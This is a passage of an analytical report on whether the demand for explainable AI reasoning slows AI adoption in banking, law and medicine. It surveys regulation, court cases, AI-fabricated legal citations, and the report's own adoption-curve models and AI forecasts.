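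In 2024, too, firms ranked other constraints above explainability. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that the largest regulatory constraint was data protection and privacy. The largest non-regulatory constraint was the safety, security and robustness of models, followed by a shortage of skilled people. Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) adds that firms expected model complexity to be among the fastest-growing risks over the next three years, so they may have ranked explainability higher since.

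The *Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a global survey of firms, AI suppliers and regulators by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), gives a similar picture. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* says that four in five firms were deploying AI at some level, but with a deep gap between early experiments and use across an institution. According to Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, the main obstacles to adoption were poor or scattered data, old computer systems and a lack of skilled staff, while lack of explainability was ranked among the top risks.

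The difference between a risk and an obstacle matters for premise 4. A firm can deploy AI despite worrying about unexplained outputs, but it can't do much with AI without usable data. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an industry survey in which explainability was the issue firms raised most often when discussing AI with supervisors. Firms asked about obstacles may count explainability as a compliance problem, as some of the finance professionals who ranked their concerns seem to have done.

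The most direct evidence of delay comes from three meetings the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025. In the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants said their risk departments remained cautious, which might delay deployment. They gave two possible causes, a shortage of AI expertise and a wish to prove thoroughly that the firm had met supervisors' expectations. They disagreed about whether this much caution was necessary.

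Several also said that as AI grows more complex, they can't keep validating models the traditional way, by understanding how inputs lead to outputs. They wanted more emphasis on tests, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. Yet they supported the British supervisor's existing guidance on models and mostly saw no need for detailed new rules about AI. This suggests that some of the delay comes from how banks interpret flexible guidance, and that banks could reduce this delay by changing their own procedures.

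Besides the difficulty of making reasoning legible, participants complained of slow contract negotiations with AI suppliers, privacy assessments, different rules in different countries, and, for some insurers, too little data about each customer. An insurer may hear from a customer only when she renews her policy or makes a claim. Nobody estimated how long each of these difficulties took to resolve, so we can't tell from the meetings which one determined when a system went live.

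### Where explanation is the binding constraint

Coding and office-productivity agents were the most common agents in the British survey. The demand for explanations probably delays coding tools very little, because a bank can run a program to see whether it works. Fraud detection is also fairly easy to validate. If a model blocks a card payment, the bank can ask the customer whether she made it, and if the model misses a fraud, she will usually complain. The bank therefore learns of many of the model's errors within weeks.

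Adoption is less advanced in customer service, where only 16% of the British firms used agents for automated communication with customers, or 34% including those that planned to. A bank's main worry here is presumably that the agent will tell a customer something false or reveal private information, so it needs a reliable agent more than one that can explain itself. Payments raise a similar problem, since a criminal might trick an agent into sending money, and an accurate explanation would come only after the money had gone.

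Capital models are different because a bank needs its supervisor's permission to use them. Dutch regulators have noted that the rules for some of these models require "plausible and intuitive" results, while AI can produce results that are less intuitive but more accurate. Greater accuracy may therefore not be enough to get permission. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk, so the requirement doesn't exclude AI altogether. It is more likely to limit the choice of models and the number of risks they cover.

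Refused credit supports all four premises most clearly. The applicant has a legal right to true reasons, the most capable language models can't reliably give them, good test results don't satisfy the law, and a lender would still owe those reasons even if it solved its data problems. An EU court ruling on credit scoring supports the same conclusion. But the duty to give reasons covers only a small part of what banks do with AI, and even lenders have a practical way around it.

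A lender can use a language model to extract income and debts from payslips and bank statements, then enter them into a readable scorecard. The lender bases the decision on the scorecard alone, so it can give the actual reasons for a refusal. The language model may still misread a payslip, but an applicant refused because of her income knows what she earns and can challenge the mistake. The lender loses any advantage the language model has over the scorecard in judging borrowers. That loss may be small for ordinary loans, where a few numbers predict repayment fairly well. It could be larger for a new business with little financial history, whose prospects depend on a plan that a scorecard can't assess.

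## Law: lawyers' tools, reasoned decisions and rights to an explanation

Giving reasons is a larger part of legal work than of medicine or banking, but people in the legal system want reasons for different purposes. A lawyer who uses AI to research a brief needs arguments that will hold up against the other side's reply. A judge has to publish reasons for her ruling. A customer whom a phone company turns down after an automated check may want to know what counted against her so that she can dispute it.

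### Research and drafting

Lawyers have a duty to check what AI writes for them, but no general duty to find out how it reached its answer. The American Bar Association, whose model rules most states follow, took this position in July 2024 in Formal Opinion 512. Under the opinion, lawyers must reasonably understand what a tool can and can't do, keep clients' information confidential, and verify the output as thoroughly as the task requires.

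Testing can replace some of this checking. Suppose a lawyer wants AI to summarise 500 contracts. She can read 30 of them herself, and if the AI's summaries of those are accurate, under the opinion she doesn't necessarily have to read the rest. An article in the National Law Review argues that past experience with a tool shouldn't reduce the checking, because developers change their tools constantly and last week's performance may not predict today's. This is a good argument against trusting a general impression that a tool is reliable, but it is weaker in the contracts example, where the lawyer can test the current version on the documents she needs summarised.

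Lawyers need to check every AI-generated citation, not just a sample, because a single invented case can get them punished. In 2023, P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited several cases that ChatGPT had made up. One southern state changed its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

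The duty to verify applies even to lawyers who don't use AI. On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled on a brief that cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted that she hadn't checked the brief enough but denied using generative AI to write the part that cited them, and the court did not determine where the cases came from. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that the court removed the citations and the arguments built on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. If she had used AI, a perfect record of its reasoning would not have helped her, because she would still have had to check the citations.

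Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the Paris business school HEC, keeps a database of legal decisions about material that AI invented. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that it held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 by November 23, 2026. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

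The number of new cases has begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. The recent figures may rise as more decisions are found, but a drop of nearly a fifth while more lawyers are using AI is still encouraging.

Tools made for lawyers also invent cases. In April 2026, a New York lawyer had to pay $2,500 over seven invented cases, which Charlotin lists as generated by a LexisNexis product. A 2025 article that the UNC library cites found that leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, though developers have since improved the tools.

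Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, lists four kinds of mistake and what catches each. The model's own account of its reasoning would help little with most of them:

| Mistake | What catches it | Would the model's reasoning help? |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Looking it up in a database | No |
| The case is real but doesn't support the point | Reading the case | Hardly |
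| A court has overturned the case or set it aside | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case | No |
| The brief concedes a point or drops a good argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | Perhaps |

The last kind is the hardest to find. Hicks cites tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A chain of thought might show why the model rejected an argument, and the lawyer could then disagree. But if the argument never came up in the reasoning, reading it wouldn't help her, and she would do better to compare the brief with the earlier filings.

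Lawyers seem to care a lot about sources. In LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, a mid-2026 survey of 543 British legal professionals, 81% were more comfortable using AI grounded in legal sources, up from 65% at the start of 2024. LexisNexis sells access to legal sources, so it has an interest in this result.

Bar associations are probably the best guide to how many lawyers use AI, because they don't sell it. State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that the share of Texas attorneys using AI rose from 30% to 62% in two years. In Florida, 80% of lawyers did not use generative AI in their practices in 2024, according to Florida Bar News' *Florida Lawyers on AI*. Companies that sell research tools or news to lawyers report higher figures for 2026, such as 83% in Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) and 94% in the LexisNexis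 survey. The lawyers who responded to these companies may be more interested in technology than the average lawyer.

Law firms have been slower than their lawyers to adopt generative AI, but they are catching up quickly. In *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms*, Blake (2026) reports that 28% of surveyed firms with 20 or more lawyers had fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11% a year earlier. Among firms with 150 or more lawyers, the share rose from 23% to 56%.

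Of the Texas lawyers who choose not to use AI, 59% cited ethical concerns. These could include confidentiality, invented cases or unease about letting a machine do professional work, so the figure provides little evidence about opacity. One of the two legal experts interviewed by Yu and colleagues thought it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. Yet 63% of the Texas lawyers who used AI used ChatGPT, the most popular tool, while 30% used the leading product made for lawyers.

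Lawyers' duty to verify AI output reduces what they gain from AI more than it stops them using it. Suppose AI saves a lawyer three hours on a brief with 20 citations, and each citation takes six minutes to check. Checking them all takes two hours, so she saves only one. Links to the right passages would shorten the checking, but an explanation of how the model wrote the brief would not. The demand for legible reasoning therefore hardly delays deployment in legal research and drafting, and checking sources should take less time as tools improve.

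### Why courts give reasons

A judge usually has to give reasons for an important decision, even if the decision is correct. The losing side uses the reasons to look for a mistake of law, and a higher court uses them to decide whether there was one. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, the reasons also bind later courts.

Suppose a court orders a landlord to compensate a tenant who fell on a broken stair. If the court's reason was that the landlord knew about the stair, the ruling won't help a tenant whose landlord didn't know, but it will if the reason was that landlords must inspect their stairs. A system that named the right winner in every case but gave no reasons would leave other landlords guessing what they had to do.

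American government agencies face a similar rule. Since the Supreme Court decided *SEC v. Chenery* in 1943, courts have judged an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, not by better ones its lawyers think of later. An agency that let AI decide benefit claims and produced explanations only when someone sued could lose on this ground alone.

Courts don't always have to give reasons for their decisions. Juries convict people without giving any, and judges decide many routine requests in one line. People accept a jury's verdict largely because of the procedure around it, in which a judge controls what evidence the jurors hear and instructs them on the law. People might one day accept unexplained AI verdicts in the same way, but building such a procedure around an AI would be a much larger change than buying a better model.

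A judge's reasons also probably do not have to describe what led her to the decision. In the early twentieth century, the American legal realists argued that judges often decide by instinct and find the reasons afterwards. Appeals still work, because a higher court tests whether the reasons are good law, not whether they caused the decision. By this standard, an AI's draft opinion could be adequate even if the reasons it gave were not how the model reached its answer.

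A fluent model could write an equally good opinion for either side. Lawyers expect a judge who rules for one tenant to apply the same rule to the next. If a model decided cases on a hidden ground, such as the tenant's neighbourhood, each opinion might look sound by itself, and only a comparison of many cases would reveal the pattern. An opinion's faithfulness to the model's actual reasons therefore matters more when AI decides thousands of cases than when a judge borrows one draft.

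### Secret scores in Wisconsin and Houston

Two American cases show how courts treat a score that only the company behind it can check. In the first, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. COMPAS rated Loomis high-risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company kept the formula secret.

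The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into his risk score, and that the judge had other grounds and would have imposed the same sentence without it. But the court barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports containing these scores must also warn judges that the formula is secret and that some studies have questioned whether such scores treat minority offenders fairly. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

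This compromise is awkward because the score was useless if the judge would have passed the same sentence without it, and if it did influence him, Loomis could not test it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

In the Houston case, the school district used a statistical system from the software company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs for scoring low, but they could not recalculate their scores because SAS kept its method secret. The district also said it would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis, which might change every other teacher's score.

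In May 2017, Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, allowed the teachers to go to trial on their claim that the district denied them fair procedure because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He rejected their other constitutional claims, including one that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify, so the claim never reached a final judgement.

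The cases seem to differ in how much depended on the score. The Wisconsin judge gave his own reasons and treated COMPAS as advice, while in Houston a score could be the main ground for dismissal. The Houston ruling supports premise 3, because evidence that the scores were useful overall did not rebut a teacher's belief that her own score was wrong.

Both cases were about trade secrets, however, and a company can end secrecy by publishing its formula. The developer of a neural network could publish every number in it, and a teacher could then rerun the calculation and confirm her score without learning why it was low. Neither court had to decide whether being able to check a score this way would be enough. If it would, these cases create demand only for results that people can verify, which opaque AI can often provide.

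### Judges and arbitrators who use AI

Arbitration is a likely place for AI to gain real power over legal decisions, because both sides choose it. An arbitrator is a private judge whom the parties agree to obey. In American commercial cases, arbitrators often don't have to give reasons unless the parties ask, and courts can overturn their decisions only on narrow grounds, such as corruption.

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes argued entirely on documents. The AI summarises each side's claims, and the parties check that the summaries are accurate. It then drafts an award with reasons, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises and signs. This is still advisory use, although the value of the human review depends on how long the arbitrator spends on the file.

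Judges use AI too, with mixed results. In 2025, a British tax judge, Christopher McNall, disclosed that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise documents in a dispute he decided without a hearing. He thought the case suited AI because it did not require him to judge anyone's honesty. That July, two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, and later acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI.

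Charlotin's database includes two stronger reactions from 2026. In April, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist, including four invented cases. In May, the Georgia Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order over invented and misrepresented cases and barred the prosecutor involved from appearing before it for six months.

People could find these errors because the decisions gave reasons and cited authorities. The losing side could not have checked a bare order to pay a sum of money in the same way. Requiring reasons is therefore a useful check on AI, but it applies only to the text of the decision. It doesn't require anyone to know how the model produced that text, so a judge who checks every citation and agrees with every step can sign an AI's draft.

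The limit on letting AI decide cases alone will probably last. Constitutions and statutes give the power to decide cases to judges and officials, so even an AI whose explanations perfectly matched its reasoning would lack that power until legislators granted it. Small commercial disputes may be the exception, because companies that want a quick, cheap answer could agree to accept an AI's award, if courts were willing to enforce it.

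### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets people demand an explanation of some automated decisions in any sector. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with her, if she explicitly consents or if a law authorises it. When the company relies on a contract or consent, she can give her side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

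A company can't avoid these duties just by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the ruling left open how much the person being scored could find out about the score.

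The court settled much of this in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian phone company had refused the contract to a customer, whom the court calls CK, because the credit-assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet gave her a poor score. The firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was good. It claimed that trade secrets excused it from telling her more. An Austrian court found the information inadequate, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling thought the firm had done enough.

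A second Austrian court appointed an expert to work out what CK should receive. The expert's list included the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor, and other scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check for consistency. The court then asked the EU court what the law required.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union required less than the expert wanted in some respects and more in others. It held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, however complex the system. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. If the real score differed from the one the firm had described to her, the firm had to explain the difference.

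This calls for an explanation that is both faithful and legible, whereas American law mainly calls for faithfulness when a lender refuses credit and legibility when software advises a doctor.

The court also gave trade secrets less protection than the judges in Wisconsin and Houston did. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that wants to protect a secret must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets normally override the right of access.

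Even opaque models may be able to meet this standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK the extent to which changes in her data would have led to a different result. A firm can calculate this without understanding its model. It could rerun her file with two more years at her present address, for example, and tell her if the new score passes. National courts still have to decide how many such changes a customer should be told about and who chooses them.

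Rerunning a file works best when the model uses a short list of facts and gives the same score every time. A language model that reads all of a customer's correspondence, and may give a different result on a second run, meets neither condition. The ruling is therefore more likely to limit which kinds of AI lenders and insurers use for decisions about individuals than to stop them automating those decisions.

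### The AI Act and American state laws

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation (RGPD, *Article 86*). It applies to decisions that a company or public body bases on the output of certain AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those for credit scoring, hiring, some kinds of insurance, and helping judges research and apply the law. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

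| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it apply if a person makes the final decision? | Usually not, unless she draws strongly on an automated score | Yes, if she bases it on the AI's output |
| Who must explain? | The organisation responsible for the automated decision, which can be the firm that made the score | The organisation that used the AI |
| What must it explain? | The procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data | The AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

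Article 86 covers more decisions but may require less explanation of the model. A bank might satisfy it by explaining that the AI estimated the risk of default, an employee compared the estimate with the applicant's income, and the income was too low. This explanation doesn't describe how the AI reached its estimate. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively, which would often require more detail. No ruling has settled how much Article 86 requires.

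The right to an explanation in Article 86 also does little for patients. Most medical AI counts as high-risk because it is part of a regulated device, but the right applies only to a separate list of high-risk uses. That list includes some medical uses, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first.

EU lawmakers have postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 2026. The duties for listed uses, such as credit scoring, moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. It is less clear whether the right to an explanation was also postponed, because the European Commission's *Article 86* places it in a separate chapter, on remedies. But the right depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, so people may struggle to use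 it before December 2027.

American states have moved in a similar direction. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 that would have required companies to tell people the main reasons for an adverse decision about matters such as jobs, loans or housing when AI contributed to it. Lawmakers postponed the law, then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower one due to take effect in January 2027. The new law still requires companies to describe the AI's role in an adverse decision.

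From January 1, 2027, California's privacy rules will require businesses that use automated technology in place of human judgement for significant decisions to give people, on request, information about the technology's logic and how it produced their outcome. However, the state's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks and hospitals hold, because federal privacy laws already cover it. The rule will therefore affect employers more than lenders or doctors.

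These postponements make it hard to argue that new explanation rights are slowing AI much today. The GDPR right is different because it is already in force, and a company can't satisfy it with good test results. It will keep limiting the use of opaque AI that makes important decisions about people by itself, until companies can explain truthfully and simply what the system did with their data. A company can avoid the limit by choosing a simpler model or by paying staff to decide each case properly. It may lose some of the benefit of automation either way, but it doesn't have to wait for better interpretability research.

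## What slower regulated adoption means for AI forecasts

A hospital that waits two years for an approval and a lender that can never let a language model refuse applicants both slow the spread of AI, but they change a forecast in different ways. The logistic curve, the usual formula for the S-shaped spread of a technology, separates the two:

s(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the share of possible users who have adopted the technology by year t. K is the ceiling, r sets how fast adoption climbs, and t0 is the midpoint, when adoption reaches half the ceiling. With K = 1 and r = 0.44 a year, adoption takes about ten years to go from 10% to 90% (2 ln 9 / 0.44). Changing one feature of the curve at a time gives:

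| | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra obstacle | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Midpoint two years later | 4% | 29% | 79% | 97% |
| Rate of 0.33, same start | 10% | 37% | 75% | 94% |
| Ceiling of 70% | 7% | 35% | 63% | 69% |

In year 5, the three slower cases are so similar that a forecaster couldn't distinguish them with a single survey from that year. By year 15, the two-year delay hardly matters, but the lower ceiling still keeps out nearly a third of users.

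The demand for legible reasoning can have any of these effects. Device review can delay the midpoint of adoption, time spent checking outputs can lower the rate, and the duty to give true reasons for refusing credit lowers the ceiling for language models that decide alone.

In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts predicted that generative AI would assist 4% of US work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. If the ceiling is 100%, a logistic curve through the first and last figures has a growth rate of about 0.33 per year and a midpoint around 2034 or 2035. The prediction already looks low, since American workers used generative AI for about 5.7% of their hours in August 2025. Manifold traders put their middle estimate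 for 2030 between 20% and 25%, though few people have traded on the question.

### How much of a delay comes from explanations

Suppose a hospital group wants AI to perform some task by itself. In this invented example, it needs four years to validate the system, five to settle who is liable, six to rebuild its workflow and three to get explanations that its committee will accept. If the group works on all four at once, it is ready after six years, and dropping the demand for explanations saves no time. If it must finish each step before starting the next, it needs 18 years, and dropping the demand saves three.

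Many real cases fall between these extremes. If the committee won't start validation until it understands the system, those two steps take a total of seven years. Work on liability and workflow goes on at the same time, so the group is ready by then, and dropping the demand to understand the system saves one year.

Most uses in medicine and finance seem closer to the parallel case, where work on explanations runs alongside other steps. An AI image reader needs device review and a hospital willing to pay for it, whether or not it provides explanations. A bank can organise its data and negotiate with suppliers while its risk staff study a model. But validating a model often includes understanding it, so a bank may have to do some of this work in sequence. Legal research has hardly any separate step for explanations.

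Neither calculation works for credit refusals. A lender that wants a language model to make credit decisions alone can't estimate how many years it would take to get true reasons from the model, and solving the lender's other problems sooner would not help.

The share of the delay due to explanations also changes as other obstacles shrink. If better software cut validation, liability and workflow to two years each, the hospital group would be ready after three years instead of six. Explanations would then be the binding constraint and would account for the last of those three years. More complaints about explainability over the next few years could therefore mean that adoption is speeding up.

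### Use that goes around institutions

Patients can ask a chatbot about their symptoms without waiting for a hospital committee to approve it. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. Long decision cycles in health care also give AI companies a reason to offer their products directly to doctors and patients. A Stanford forecast for 2026, excerpted by The Living Library, was that developers would get frustrated with these delays.

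Clients can also use AI without involving their law firms. The National Law Review reports a survey in which the share of corporate legal departments using generative AI rose from 23% to 52% in a year. Of these in-house teams, 64% expected to rely less on outside lawyers because of it. A company's own lawyers can draft a contract with AI even if its law firm hasn't approved the tool.

Staff also use AI before their employers have worked out how to use it. Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* found that 74% of professionals use AI several times a week, while many of their organisations struggle to put a strategy into daily practice. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to lawyers, and its respondents are probably keener on AI than most workers. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a set of predictions about American jobs, puts daily AI use at only 15% of workers in May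 2026.

Doctors who use AI before their hospital adopts it can hide much of an institutional delay. Suppose a two-year delay means that 29% of hospitals have an AI tool instead of 50%. If every doctor in those hospitals uses AI, and half the doctors elsewhere do too, about 65% of doctors use it, compared with 75% without the delay. The delay lowers adoption by 21 percentage points among hospitals but only about 10 among doctors.

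But a doctor with a private chatbot account gets less from AI than one whose hospital has connected it to patients' records. Thomson Reuters found that 64% of professionals at law firms with a clear AI strategy said AI met or exceeded their expectations, compared with 29% at firms with no strategy. Some of that difference may be because firms that find AI useful are more likely to write a strategy. Some decisions, such as prescribing a controlled drug or approving a loan, also can't be made unofficially, so going around institutions mostly increases the use of AI for advice.

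Using chatbots in place of regulated services also makes growth harder to measure. A patient who asks a chatbot instead of paying for an appointment may be better off, but the official accounts record less medical output.

### Forecasts of what AI can do

Forecasts of AI's abilities depend very little on how quickly hospitals, banks or courts adopt AI, because AI companies can use new models in their own research. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. One of the group's main milestones is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

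Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate when an automated coder will arrive mainly from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In August, Kokotajlo's middle estimate was that AI had sped them up by a factor of 2. He expected the amount above 1 to double every five months and estimated that the automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028. The calculation does not include how quickly hospitals or other regulated organizations adopt AI.

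Lifland and his co-authors also extrapolate from AI companies' revenue, which regulated sectors affect only slightly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that the leading company's revenue is growing five- to sevenfold a year. If slower adoption by hospitals, banks and law firms cut that revenue by a fifth, the company would reach any given revenue less than two months late, assuming fivefold growth (ln 1.25 / ln 5 = 0.14 years). A lasting shortfall could matter more if it led investors to fund fewer data centres.

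The group has changed its forecasts by years for reasons unrelated to regulated sectors. In January 2026, Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's own median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

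In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) became more confident of a fast timeline. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The main new evidence came from METR, an organisation that measures AI's abilities. It estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

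Other forecasters expect powerful AI much later. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a LEAP survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence roughly as AI on sale that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists and, if that happens, expected it in 2050. AI that is on sale could meet this definition even if no bank used it.

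The gap between 2027 and 2050 is partly due to different definitions. Even so, a forecaster who is unsure by a decade or more about when AI will gain certain abilities has little reason to adjust her dates for a delay of two or three years in regulated professions.

Some forecasts of harm also don't depend on how quickly institutions adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026 that an attacker can misuse AI without going through the slow process of organisational adoption.

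### Forecasts of growth and jobs

Growth, productivity and employment depend on how widely people use AI, so slow adoption affects forecasts of all three. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants gave one forecast of annual US growth based on everything they believed, and separate forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

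| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029 with rapid AI progress | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049 with rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists expected growth to stay close to its recent rate, even though on average they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The reason they mentioned most often was slow and uneven adoption. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about long-run growth and jobs mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it will arrive. The speed of adoption is therefore close to the centre of the dispute, although the survey covers the whole economy and most of it ended before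 this year's largest advances.

Medicine, finance and law together produce roughly 16% of US GDP, based on the Bureau of Economic Analysis's industry accounts. Health care and social assistance produce between 7% and 8%, finance and insurance about as much, and legal services a little over 1%. Health spending is much higher, at about 18% of GDP, but it includes drugs and equipment that other industries make.

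Suppose AI would eventually raise output in all three sectors by 15%, and that adoption would follow the ten-year curve above. A three-year delay leaves adoption at 21% in the year when it would have reached 50%. The sectors then produce about 4.3% less than they would without the delay (0.29 × 15%). Because they make up 16% of GDP, GDP is about 0.7% lower, or more than $200 billion a year for the United States.

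The effect on growth is smaller and later reverses. The delay lowers annual GDP growth by about 0.1 percentage points in the five years before that point, then raises it by about 0.05 points in the next five years as the delayed sectors catch up. A forecaster who expects slow adoption should therefore lower her near-term growth forecast and may have to raise it for later years.

Only part of this delay would be due to the demand for legible reasoning. If the obstacles were overcome in sequence, as in the 18-year example, the demand would account for a sixth of the delay, or six months of the three years, and would lower GDP in the same year by about 0.13%. If they were overcome in parallel and another obstacle took longest, the demand would add no delay. The demand might affect only delegated decisions. If those accounted for a tenth of AI's benefit in these sectors, a three-year delay caused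 entirely by the demand for explanations would lower GDP by about 0.07%.

Whether these effects are large depends on how much growth one expects from AI. Karger and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. They also cite the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to growth in labour productivity where exposure to AI is high. Losing 0.1 points would matter little if the OECD is right. If Acemoglu is right, the three-year delay could not cause a loss that large, because AI would never have raised output in these sectors by anything like 15%.

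The example probably understates how much delay would reduce growth if AI becomes very powerful, because it treats the sectors' share of the economy as fixed. Economists have long noticed that when productivity rises in most industries, the others become relatively expensive and take up more of the economy. Suppose productivity doubled everywhere except in medicine, finance and law, and people still wanted the same mix of goods and services. Producing what once took 100 workers would then take 58, with 16 in those three sectors and 42 in the rest. The three sectors would employ 28% of workers instead of 16%, and total output could rise by only 72% instead of doubling. Delay in regulated sectors therefore changes a forecast of ordinary growth only slightly, but it is a serious objection to a forecast of explosive growth.

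Employment is also more exposed than GDP, because health care and social assistance provide about one in seven US jobs. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists expected care and service work to grow from 46% of the labour force in 2025 to 57% in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. Metaculus's forecasters expect health employment in Washington State to keep growing through 2027, largely unaffected by AI, but they expect large job losses among American lawyers and financial specialists over the next decade.

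That last forecast is compatible with strong demand for legible reasoning. A law firm whose partners check and sign everything may still need fewer junior lawyers to draft it. AI can therefore reduce employment even when it only advises, and a rule that keeps a person in charge of each case protects far fewer jobs than people might assume.

### Whether better AI removes the obstacles

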